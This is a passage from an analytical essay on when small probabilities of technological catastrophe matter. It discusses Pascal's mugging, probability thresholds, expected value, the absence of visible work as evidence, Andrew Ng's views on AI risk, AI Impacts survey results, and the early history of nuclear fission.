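The yearly figure is usually a guess, and people can't easily tell 0.1% from 2% by intuition. Over fifty years, an attempt is very unlikely at 0.1% a year but likely at 2%.

Assuming a constant yearly chance can also mislead. The chance may rise as tools get cheaper and more people learn to use them. If it starts at 0.1% and doubles every ten years, the fifty-year total is about 27%, not far from the 22% in the constant case. But the chance in the first decade is only 1%, compared with 5% in the constant case, and nearly half of the total comes from the last decade. The yearly chance can also fall, as it may have for cloning once the excitement over Dolly faded and stem-cell researchers found an easier method.

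Using a constant rate also assumes the conjecture, because any yearly chance above zero makes an attempt almost certain over a long enough period. But someone who says 0.5% may mean that there is an even chance that nobody will ever want the technology, and otherwise a 1% chance of an attempt each year. The chance in the first year is still 0.5%, but the chance over a hundred years drops from 39% to 32%, and it can never exceed 50% however long the period.

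We can be confident that something will happen eventually and still have very little idea when. If the chance of an attempt is a constant 0.5% a year, one is nearly certain within a thousand years, but the chance of one in the next decade is only about 5%. Bostrom compares long-range prediction to a journey in which nobody may know where a traveller will be after one hour, but it may be easy to predict that she will have arrived after five. That is a fair defence of predicting eventual outcomes, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide what to do now.

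A technology may arrive soon even when the estimated chance of that is low. According to Salvo's *Sheep Astray* (2016), an article hostile to human cloning, most scientists before Dolly expected the first cloned mammal to be at least 15 to 20 years away. The article may exaggerate their surprise, since researchers had already cloned sheep from embryo cells in the 1980s, but cloning from an adult animal did come sooner than many expected.

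An attempt can also fail. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 50% chance that physics allows the technology, if so a 22% chance that a serious attempt begins within fifty years, and a 20% chance that such an attempt succeeds. Multiplying the three gives about 2%, and people disagree about whether a chance that small should affect what anyone does.

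## Deciding when a probability is too small to count

Whether people can reasonably ignore a chance depends on what might happen and what it would take to guard against it. Most people would go ahead with a picnic despite a 2% chance of rain but wouldn't board an aeroplane that had the same chance of crashing.

Under the break-even test for expected value, a probability is non-negligible for a particular measure if it is above the chance at which that measure breaks even. At a 2% chance of a $100 billion disaster, the $2 million study is worth funding but the $3 billion of defences are not, so anyone who calls the chance negligible should say for which measure.

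People often judge a danger by how remote it feels, but that feeling depends on how strange and distant the danger is as well as how likely it is. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a cyclist runs about a one-in-a-million risk of death every 35 miles. Many cyclists wear helmets, and nobody considers the precaution far-fetched. A 1% chance of catastrophe from an unfamiliar technology may feel more remote than the cyclist's risk, though it is ten thousand times as high.

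The main objection to this definition is that the break-even chance shrinks towards zero as the damage grows.

### The Pascal objection

The AI researcher Oren Etzioni criticized this kind of reasoning in a 2020 article for MIT Technology Review. He accused theorists such as Bostrom of wanting people to plan for very unlikely disasters as though they were inevitable. "This is a silly argument: it can be used to justify just about anything," he wrote.

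Etzioni compared the argument to the wager of the seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal, who argued that people should act as if the Christian God exists because otherwise they risk everlasting hell. But an anti-Christian God might instead send people to hell for every Christian act. Etzioni thought betting on this God was just as reasonable, so infinite costs can support contradictory conclusions.

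Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) had presented a version of the problem without infinite losses eleven years earlier. In it, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet anyway, in return for a larger payment the next day. Pascal thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting ten times his money back. When the mugger promises 2,000 times as much, Pascal lowers his estimate because he doubts the man is that rich.

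The mugger then claims to have magic powers. Pascal admits a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the man has them and will keep his word, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Multiplying the two gives an expected gain of 100 happy days. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, so he hands it over.

Pascal could have kept lowering his estimate of the chance that the mugger would deliver as the promises grew. That worked when the mugger promised money, because Pascal knew roughly how much money muggers have. When the mugger promised magic, Pascal had no similar knowledge to judge how fast to lower his estimate.

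Technologies can raise the same problem. The table shows what a $2 million study is worth at different probabilities if it would avert 1% of the damage.

| Chance of the disaster | Expected saving if the damage is $100 billion | Damage at which the study breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 million | $4 billion |
| 1% | $10 million | $20 billion |
| 1 in a million | $1,000 | $200 trillion |
| 1 in a quadrillion | A ten-thousandth of a cent | $200 billion trillion |

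The last figure is nearly two billion years of present world output. Some people believe the stakes are that large because they count everyone who might ever live. If they value the loss at a million trillion trillion dollars (10³⁰), a one-in-a-quadrillion chance gives the study an expected saving of $10 trillion. Even if that probability is a thousand times too high, the saving is still $10 billion, which is a thousand times the saving in the 1% row. The loss is so large that evidence about its probability hardly affects the decision.

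At a probability of 1% or 5%, the study is worth its cost even if the damage it addresses is no worse than a large hurricane's. This suggests that we can test whether an argument has Pascal's problem by capping the stakes at an ordinary disaster and seeing whether the argument still works.

*Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argued that the chance of human-level AI arriving soon might be small but was much higher than the daily chance of a car accident. Anyone who calls preparing for such AI a Pascal's wager must therefore say the same about wearing a seat belt. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, another forum post, suggested that Etzioni himself would not call it one if the probability were more than tiny. If so, the disagreement is about the probability, for which Etzioni gave no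 figure.

Gregory Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, proposes that nobody should dismiss a risk of one in a million or higher as Pascalian. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and he puts the chance of a fatal crash from engine failure below one in a million per flight. Airlines still make pilots practise for engine failure. This example is weaker than it looks, because airlines operate millions of flights a year and can expect even rare failures to occur. His asteroid example avoids this problem. He puts the chance of a planet-killing impact between one in a million and one in ten million per century, and thinks most people are glad that astronomers look out for one.

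Even when a risk is large, the chance that any one person's effort will matter can be tiny. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a stranger in a pub tries to persuade a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint by citing plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it. The $2 million study is much more likely to matter than buying the pint. But if it has a 1% chance of preventing a disaster that is itself 1% likely, the chance that it makes the difference is still only 1 in 10,000, which at least one eminent writer has treated as zero.

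### Where people have drawn the line

Discounting small probabilities is an old idea. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) cites a 1714 letter in which the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli said that people must treat very small probabilities as zero.

In 1777, the French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon proposed treating any chance of 1 in 10,000 or less as zero. Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010) translate his argument in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*. Buffon used mortality tables that gave odds of 10,189 to 1 that a man of 56 would survive the next day. He argued that a healthy man of that age does not worry about dying within 24 hours, even though people fear nothing more than death. If a man insisted on buying a ticket every day in a lottery with one prize and 10,000 blanks, Buffon suggested betting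 him at even odds that he would die before he won.

Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, liked the method but thought the number was too high, because the tables include people who are already ill. He thought the risk for a healthy man was nearer 1 in 100,000. The historian Edward Gibbon objected to the method itself. In his *Memoirs of My Life and Writings* (1796), he agrees that people ignore the chance of dying today, but says "our courage is the effect of thoughtlessness, rather than of reflection". He asks whether any of 10,000 people would feel easy if a public lottery were about to choose one of them to die.

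Gibbon was right that what people ignore is a poor guide to what they should ignore. Buffon's case also shows how a threshold can mislead. A man who treats each day's risk of dying as zero never has a reason to make a will, yet at those odds he has a more than 60% chance of dying within 10,000 days, or about 27 years.

Later writers have proposed very different thresholds. Kosonen's *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* reports that the mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, for reasons similar to Buffon's. Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) argues that people should discount very small probabilities to zero whatever the stakes, because otherwise they will needlessly end up poor and close to death. According to Kosonen, Monton suggests a threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is just high enough for Pascal to refuse the mugger, though he lets it vary between people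 within reason. The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends a weaker rule, which allows rational people to ignore tiny probabilities but doesn't require them to.

The old actuarial treatise *On the value of annuities and reversionary payments* had already called the choice of fraction arbitrary. But dismissing a 1% chance of disaster would require a far higher threshold than any of these writers proposed.

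### How thresholds fail

A simple threshold fails when a decision has many possible outcomes. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that picks a whole number at random between −1 and some very large number, and pays that many dollars. If the largest number is a million, only one of the 1,000,002 results loses money, and anyone should play. But each result has a chance of about one in a million, so a follower of Buffon would have to ignore all of them and would have no basis for a decision.

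Kosonen also objects that someone who follows the rule sees no difference between a free ticket with a tiny chance of a prize and no ticket, although the ticket can only help.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version called *tail discounting*. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the two extremes, except to break ties. An outcome belongs to the bad extreme if the chance of getting something that bad or worse is below the threshold. In Pruss's game, this removes a few of the lowest and highest payments and leaves the rest, so the player accepts. But Kosonen notes that someone who discounts this way can end up paying to keep something they could have kept for free.

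### Following expected value all the way

The alternative is to let tiny probabilities count in full, which Beckstead and Thomas show is hard to avoid. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and works 99.9% of the time. He then offers a hundred years, with a chance of success only 0.1% lower, and so on. Each trade looks worth taking. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so the person almost certainly dies that night.

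There are three possible responses, all uncomfortable. One is to refuse at least one trade that offers a vastly bigger prize at a slightly lower chance of winning, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. Another is to accept every trade, which they call recklessness. The third is to deny that the final ticket must be better than the first if each ticket is better than the one before. They find both timidity and recklessness implausible.

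Hayden Wilkinson defends recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* explains one of his arguments, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose that a safe option is certain to create one happy life, and a risky option has a 2% chance of creating 99. On a distant planet that nobody here can affect, there is a 2% chance that no happy lives exist and a 1% chance of each number from 1 to 98. The risky option happens to succeed exactly when the planet has none.

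Across both places, the safe option gives a 2% chance of a total of 1 life and a 1% chance of each total from 2 to 99. The risky option gives a 1% chance of each total from 1 to 98 and a 2% chance of 99. The only difference is that the risky option moves a 1% chance from a total of 1 to a total of 99, so it must be better. If events on a planet that nobody can affect should not change what people do here, the risky option is better whatever the planet is like. The argument still works with a chance of two in a million if the prize is large enough and the planet's list of possible populations is long enough.

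Rejecting fanaticism means rejecting at least one of two principles: that distant planets should not influence decisions on Earth, or that a better chance of more good lives is better. But Kosonen also shows that these principles contradict each other when applied to gambles with infinitely many outcomes, and that people who follow fanaticism can lose money just as tail discounters can. Beckstead and Thomas add that reckless theories rank even a tiny chance of an infinite reward above any certain finite one. Kosonen calls the debate inconclusive.

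Others look for reasons within ordinary decision theory to refuse the mugger. Hiller and Hasan argue that Pascal may ignore the offer if refusing it might bring him many equally unlikely rewards that nobody has mentioned. Etzioni's anti-Christian God is a similar objection to the original wager. This reply works only if the possibilities are balanced. When Teller worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, he had a specific reason, and nobody had a matching reason to think that a bomb would prevent such a fire.

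In Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates. An error of 1 in 10 quadrillion would double the probability he gave the mugger, and nobody can judge their beliefs that precisely. The same error would make no practical difference to a 1% estimate.

Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* likens the difficulty that tiny probabilities pose for expected value to that of a physical theory that fails only at extremely small masses or extremely high speeds. Engineers still use Newton's laws to build bridges, although those laws fail near the speed of light. Similarly, someone deciding whether to study a technology with a 2% chance of causing a disaster can use expected value without first settling how to treat tiny probabilities, such as the chance that magic works.

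### Two hundred technologies

Even a threshold of 1%, which many people would find cautious enough, can lead people to overlook a serious risk. Suppose 200 possible technologies each have an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe this century. Small chances add up across technologies as they do across years, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18%. Someone who applies the 1% threshold to each technology will still dismiss all 200.

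This is the grouping problem, in which the verdict depends on how people divide up the list, even though the danger stays the same. If they treat the 200 technologies as a single category, the risk is far above the threshold. Kosonen takes division further by imagining the chance of a catastrophic pandemic split into hours, so that the risk is tiny in any given hour, such as between one and two o'clock on 4 January 2055. Lewis makes the same point about looking both ways before crossing a road, which hardly matters on any single occasion but matters a good deal over a lifetime.

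Expected value avoids the problem because 200 separate chances of 0.1% add up to the same expected damage however anyone groups them. Tail discounting also does better than a simple threshold. At a 1% threshold, it would ignore only the roughly 0.1% chance of three or more catastrophes in the century.

Grouping risks does not help if each decision-maker still looks only at their own contribution. Kosonen describes an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting it. If enough of them fire, they will probably save the planet. But if firing costs a little and each operator ignores tiny chances of making a difference, nobody fires. She argues that people should consider what they can achieve together. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* reports her estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce the risk of human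 extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. A single donor's share of that reduction would be much smaller.

The 18% figure assumes that the risks are independent. If one hidden fact would make all 200 technologies dangerous or all of them safe, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as low as 0.1%. Someone could also raise the figure by adding to the list. With 2,000 entries at 0.1% each, the chance of a catastrophe this century would be 86%. If earlier centuries had carried a risk that high, such catastrophes would probably have happened already, although past technologies may be a poor guide to more powerful ones. Anyone who gives 0.1% to every item on a long list should check whether the total is believable.

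### Choosing among them

Once small chances count, many technologies compete with each other and with existing problems for money and attention. Etzioni complained that speculation about AI catastrophe distracted people from AI's effects on jobs and from discrimination in criminal sentencing and credit scoring. Lewis thinks a much lower risk makes a cause much less promising, other things being equal, but doesn't justify dismissing it without comparing it with other causes.

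The choice of comparison matters. In this invented example, each technology could have its own $2 million study.

| Technology | Chance of disaster | Damage | Expected damage | Share the study averts | Saving per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely but mild | 10% | $10 billion | $1 billion | 1% | $5 |
| Severe but hard to prevent | 1% | $500 billion | $5 billion | 0.1% | $2.50 |
| Unlikely but easier to prevent | 0.5% | $150 billion | $750 million | 4% | $15 |

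The mild technology ranks first by probability, and the severe one ranks first by expected damage. The unlikely technology ranks last on both measures, but money spent on it does the most good. The damage prevented per dollar is the best guide to spending, though it requires the most guesswork, because someone has to estimate what a study would achieve.

Probability estimates can also differ greatly in quality. Kosonen quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human goals and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. These estimates are far higher than Lewis's figure for asteroids, but they are one person's judgement, while the asteroid figure is based on a record of past impacts. If people rank 200 technologies using rough guesses, those at the top will tend to be the ones whose dangers somebody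 has overestimated. It therefore makes sense to move the least supported estimates towards the average before comparing them.

How an estimate changes under scrutiny is also informative. A commenter on Lewis's post described school debates in which one side claims that a disaster is 1% likely. A critic argues the figure down to 0.1% in a minute, and to 0.01% in another. If the critic has five more equally good arguments but no time to give them, the audience should expect that the figure would keep falling. Organisers could give every candidate technology a day of expert review, and spend more only on those whose estimates hold up. At $1,000 a day, reviewing 200 technologies would cost $200,000.

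Preparation that helps against many technologies at once can be worthwhile even when studying each one separately is not. If a technology has a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, a $2 million study that averts 1% of that damage saves only $1 million in expectation. Separate studies of 200 such technologies would cost $400 million and save $200 million. A single programme that averted 1% of the damage from all 200 would also save $200 million, so it would be worth funding if it cost less than that.

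Public health agencies already work this way. The reply to Etzioni points out that by his logic nobody should fund these agencies to prepare for a pandemic until a particular local outbreak has begun to spread. Much of what they build, such as laboratories and disease surveillance, is useful whichever germ arrives. But general preparation works only against dangers that share a remedy. Stocks of respirators would help against many airborne diseases, natural or engineered, but would not protect bank records from a quantum computer.

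Most institutions will still want a shorter list. They could easily get one by applying the deferral criterion, which means crossing off every technology that nobody is working on.

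## What it shows that nobody seems to be working on it

Crossing off every technology that nobody is working on would leave a short list. Whether it would contain the right technologies depends on how much we can infer about the future from a lack of work. Andrew Ng, whose comparison with Mars is the best-known argument for waiting, knew his field as a practitioner.

### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015 Ng was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu and had previously built AI systems at Google. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had been warning that AI might wipe out humanity, and a journalist asked Ng about the risk. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he replied that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said colonists might face that problem in hundreds of years, and people might even be dying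 of pollution there, but working on it now would not be productive.

He said that people building AI saw no realistic path from their current work to software that turned evil. He thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Translation programs, for example, had processed far more English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. An evil AI might come in hundreds or thousands of years, but that was so far away that he said, "I don't know how to productively work on that." He was more worried about jobs.

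Ng claimed that no current work led to general AI, which is not quite the same as claiming that nobody was trying to build it. The same article mentions Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind had already stated its aim of building general AI, and who had made an ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google. If Ng was right, neither DeepMind nor anyone else had begun a serious attempt, since that requires a route that informed people think could work.

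Being unable to work on a danger is reassuring only if the danger is far away, so Ng's argument depends mainly on his claim about timing. But Ng himself said in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, an answer he wrote while at Baidu, that everyone in the field hoped for a breakthrough but nobody could predict when one would come. If so, nobody could be confident that a breakthrough was centuries away.

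### The case for waiting

Ng had a better argument about priorities. He wrote that fear of killer AI was already causing leaders to spend resources on "a phantom" while job losses needed attention. In a 2017 talk, he repeated the Mars comparison and added that hype about evil AI was helping to whitewash the problem of jobs (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). People who lose their jobs can describe what they need, and a government can see whether its help is working, but anyone preparing for an unbuilt technology has to guess what it will be like and may prepare for the wrong thing.

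Some invented figures show how much waiting could save. Suppose there are 200 possible technologies, someone will seriously try to build ten of them in the next twenty years, and nobody can yet tell which ten. Studying all 200 at $2 million each would cost $400 million, including $380 million for technologies that nobody tries to build. Someone who waited for the attempts could spend $20 million studying each of the ten, with a real design to look at, for half the total cost.

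This is a good case for waiting if outsiders can tell when an attempt begins and if protective measures will then be ready in time. People can still discuss the subject while they wait. According to a comment on the forum post *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI is short for "unfriendly AI"), Yann LeCun said that human-level AI was not near and that important issues would arise when it was. He thought people should talk about those issues in the meantime, but not act.

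### How much the absence of work reveals

Suppose someone puts the chance of a serious attempt within twenty years at 10%, then searches for signs of work and finds none. If an attempt is coming, the chance of finding nothing is 60%, because the people who will make it may not have started or may not have told anyone. If no attempt is coming, the chance is 95%, which leaves 5% for false alarms such as Clonaid's announcement of a cloned baby.

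Imagine 1,000 technologies like this. An attempt is coming for 100 of them, and the search finds no work on 60 of those. It also finds no work on 855 of the other 900. That makes 915 technologies with no visible work, of which 60, or about 6.6%, will see an attempt. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.066

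Finding no work has therefore lowered the chance of an attempt by about a third. Finding some would have changed it much more, raising it from 10% to 47%, because the search finds work on 40 of the technologies that someone will attempt and 45 of those that no one will.

Suppose an attempt has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a $100 billion disaster. The expected savings from the $2 million study that averts 1% of the damage are then $10 million before the search and $6.6 million after it, which is still more than three times the study's cost.

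The result depends heavily on the 60%. The table keeps everything else the same.

| Chance of finding no work if an attempt is coming | Chance of an attempt after finding no work | Expected saving from the $2 million study |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | $0.6 million |
| 20% | 2.3% | $2.3 million |
| 60% | 6.6% | $6.6 million |
| 90% | 9.5% | $9.5 million |

With the figures in the top row, the deferral criterion gives the right answer, because the study is no longer worth its cost. Those figures might suit a project that needs thousands of people, an enormous site and decades of public funding, since anyone who was going to build it within twenty years would probably have started by now. The bottom row is closer to something that one laboratory could make in a couple of years. Anyone who is going to try probably hasn't started yet, so finding no work now is very weak evidence that nobody will.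 For the same reason, a lack of work is usually better evidence about the next two years than about the next twenty.

These figures also apply only if somebody has searched. Someone who believes that nobody is working on a technology, but has never looked, would probably believe it whether or not an attempt was coming, so their estimate should stay at 10%.

How soon work on a technology might begin also depends on why nobody is working on it now. Few people want a genetic copy of themselves, and that is unlikely to change quickly. But if researchers are only waiting for a tool that people in another field are making cheaper, work could begin suddenly.

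### Work that outsiders cannot see

Builders sometimes hide a project because they have become serious about it. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov detected one such project early in 1942 while visiting a university library in Voronezh. Then an air force lieutenant, he had gone there to see how physicists abroad had responded to the discovery he and Konstantin Petrzhak made in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously.

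He found no response, and he also found that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, although physicists had produced about a hundred papers on it in 1939. He concluded that the work had become secret because the Americans were trying to build a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to build one too. He was right about the secrecy and the reason for it. His letter probably mattered less than people sometimes suggest, since Soviet spies had already reported on British work towards a bomb.

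Someone applying the deferral criterion in the same library might have concluded that fission had turned out to be a dead end. The absence of papers was informative because so many had been published before. They could also have stopped appearing because many physicists had left their usual research to work on radar. Suppose Flyorov initially thought a weapons programme was 50% likely, and that the papers would disappear 90% of the time if there was one and 20% of the time if there wasn't. Their disappearance would have raised his estimate to about 82%.

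Outsiders can also miss work because it has another name. Few people improving translation software in 2015 would have said they were working on artificial general intelligence, and Ng pointed to machine translation as a sign of how far AI had to go. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a type of neural network, and tested it mainly on translation. Companies later used it to build large language models, which they now use to pursue artificial general intelligence. In the answer he wrote at Baidu, Ng had also noted that AI depended on hand-labelled data and that methods without this limit looked exciting. Language models largely avoided the limit by learning to predict the next word in ordinary text.

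A small group may also be far ahead of its colleagues. In 1933, while the physicist Ernest Rutherford was dismissing atomic power, Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction that would make it possible. Because it takes only one person to attempt a new technology, the work of most people in a field is weak evidence about what its most unusual members will do next.

### What AI researchers said about working on it now

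Asking researchers directly avoids some of these problems. Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. The group summarises the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. It then asks separately how important this problem is and how valuable it is to work on it today, compared with other problems in AI.

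In the 2016 survey, which 352 of 1,634 researchers answered, 70% thought Russell's problem was at least moderately important. But 63% thought working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other AI problems, and only about 8% thought it was more valuable. Many researchers evidently agreed with Russell about the problem but didn't think it was urgent.

This only partly supports the deferral criterion. A researcher might rank Russell's problem below better image recognition and still want somebody to work on it. In the same survey, 47% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and only 11% wanted a lower one.

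*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in 2023, 54% of respondents called the problem very important or among the most important problems in the field, up from 39% in 2016. But respondents still did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. One reason may be that 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. People reasonably avoid problems on which they expect little progress, but hard problems also tend to take longer, which is a reason to start earlier.

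AI Impacts carried out its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 72% of the 1,580 respondents wanted more AI safety research. The median respondent gave a 10% chance, up from 5% a year earlier, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Support for more safety research in general doesn't show whether Russell's problem deserves priority over others, but it does show that most of these researchers don't want to leave safety until later.

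Only about a tenth of the people invited responded, so the figures may not represent the whole field. AI Impacts also thinks the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences it used to find participants. The reason is more likely to be commercial secrecy than a weapons programme, but the published literature has still become a poorer guide to what the most advanced groups are doing, as it did in Flyorov's case.

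### Ng's argument since the companies began

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others now openly pursue general AI with very large budgets, so anyone following the deferral criterion should have started to worry. The blog post *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023) makes this point.

Ng has made other arguments instead. In 2023 many AI researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Fox Business' *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no 'meaningful risk'* quotes his response, "I don't get it". He accepted that AI brought risks such as bias, job losses and concentration of power, but could not see how it would lead to extinction. In *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), a letter in his newsletter The Batch, he blamed some of the fear on companies that wanted governments to burden their competitors with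 regulation, and on entrepreneurs who used that fear to attract investors.

He no longer writes as though general AI must be centuries away. In his New Year letter for 2026 in The Batch, he asked whether people would finally achieve it that year and proposed a test to decide. In September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, he told Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science". Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’* reports that he also accepted there were real dangers, including cyberattacks, and wanted the industry to improve its testing and safeguards.

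Ng is more consistent than the blogger's joke suggests. He said in 2015 that he saw no realistic path to an evil AI, and he still sees none to extinction. But his case now depends on the danger being unreal or manageable, and the fact that there are now serious attempts to build the technology does not settle whether it is. His point about motives is a good reason to be careful with what companies claim, but a company can also profit from playing down the dangers of its products.

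His view of what people can usefully do has changed more. According to NetEase's *吴恩达最新播客* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview, he compared AI to aircraft, which engineers can never control perfectly but can make safe enough. If the comparison is right, there is plenty of useful work to do now. But engineers made aircraft safe partly by investigating crashes, so the comparison does not cover irreversible disasters.

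### Whether the time to start ever comes

Someone who says it is too early to prepare should be able to say when to start. One simple rule would be to start twenty years before the technology is likely to arrive. AI Impacts has repeatedly asked when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and Portfolio gives the answers from each survey.

| Survey | Year with a 50% chance | When to start under the twenty-year rule |
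|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2041 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2039 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2027 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2022 |

The forecasts are too unstable to use for deciding when to begin. In 2023, people following the rule would have believed that they had four more years to wait. A year later, they would have learned that they were already two years late. The researchers may also be wrong about the date. In the 2024 survey, their answer for automating every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, was 2098.

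People can also wait for a particular capability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September 2026. Musk had signed an open letter asking for a pause in 2023, but The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes Amodei as saying that year was different because its models could not act coherently as agents in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. These conditions are definite, but they would have been a more useful guide if the industry had agreed on them in 2023.

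By the time conditions like these are met, slowing down may be difficult. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacked the tools to coordinate a slowdown. One signatory wanted people to build those tools "before we need them". When the chief executives made their own appeal in September, TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that experts questioned whether a slowdown could work, and that China had called the idea a "Cold War tactic".

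A debate can therefore go from "too early" to "too late" without a period in between when most people agree to act. This can happen even when everyone argues in good faith, because different people usually make the two claims. Ng, for instance, has never relied on the claim that it is too late. The "too late" claim also applies more to slowing development than to research or testing, which people can still expand after the companies have begun. But if a restriction is only practical before builders start competing, people who wait for visible competition will never support it in time.

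Ng's comparison is persuasive partly because Mars could hardly become overcrowded suddenly. "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" he wrote, which suggests that people could sensibly start thinking about overcrowding when they land. Every early settler would have to arrive by rocket, and even a fast-growing colony would need generations to fill a planet. People could ignore the problem until the first landing and still have decades to deal with it.

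## When a field becomes serious: nuclear fission from 1933 to 1942

The physicists who wondered in the 1930s whether anyone could release the energy in atomic nuclei had no event to wait for that was as hard to miss as a first landing on Mars would be. An atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima less than twelve years after the most eminent of them dismissed the idea.

Five kinds of event might have signaled that the field was becoming serious: someone states a mechanism by which the technology would work, demonstrates the key physical effect, makes a credible estimate of a design, commits large funds, or builds a working prototype. All five happened with fission, and historians can date them.

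### 1933 to 1938: a mechanism without an element

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, said that anyone who talked of using atomic energy was "talking moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) gives a fuller wording, which limits the claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge", though people often quote it as a flat prediction. He was right on those terms. His colleagues had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them, but only about one proton in a hundred million succeeded, so the machine used far more energy than the reactions released. He may also have had private doubts, since around 1930 he had told a senior defence official that such experiments might one day matter to the country's defence.

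Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled Germany, read about the speech in a newspaper. Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences* that he was crossing a London street when he saw how the obstacle might disappear. Neutrons carry no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could split two more nuclei, and so on, in a nuclear chain reaction. Edward Teller explains in an interview on Web of Stories that one neutron would become about a thousand after ten steps and about a million after twenty.

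Szilard didn't know which element could sustain a chain reaction. He favoured beryllium, which looked suitable only because the published mass of helium was wrong. From March 1934 he applied for patents that described the chain reaction and its *critical mass*, the smallest amount of material that can keep one going. He had read a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's cities, and he wanted to keep the crucial patent secret. The only way he could do that was to assign it to the British Admiralty.

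He also wanted £2,000 to hire someone to test all ninety-two elements. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money and failed. Most leading physicists doubted that nuclear energy could be released for practical use. Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become". Frédéric Joliot, who had just won a Nobel Prize with his wife Irène Joliot-Curie for creating artificial radioactivity, was a prominent exception. He expected scientists to learn to set off explosive chain reactions.

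Even Szilard, the field's most committed believer, gave up in late 1938. On 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. That same month, two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium bombarded with neutrons had produced barium, an element with little more than half its mass. Anyone who relied on Szilard's judgment would have stopped following the field just as Hahn and Strassmann made the essential discovery.

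### 1939: the effect, and very little money

Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nuclei had split in two, which Frisch named fission. Each split released about 200 million electronvolts, compared with a few electronvolts for the most energetic chemical reactions. Bohr and Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist who had recently moved to Columbia University in New York, announced the discovery in Washington on 26 January 1939. In California, J. Robert Oppenheimer at first offered a proof that fission was impossible. He changed his mind within hours, after seeing the electrical pulses from fission on a screen, and was soon talking about bombs.

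A chain reaction still required fission to release enough neutrons. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in one afternoon. Fermi's group and Joliot's group in Paris found them too. The Columbia physicists estimated about two neutrons per fission, and Joliot's team estimated between three and four. The true figure is about 2.5. Fermi recalled in a later talk that a slightly higher or lower number might have decided whether a chain reaction was possible.

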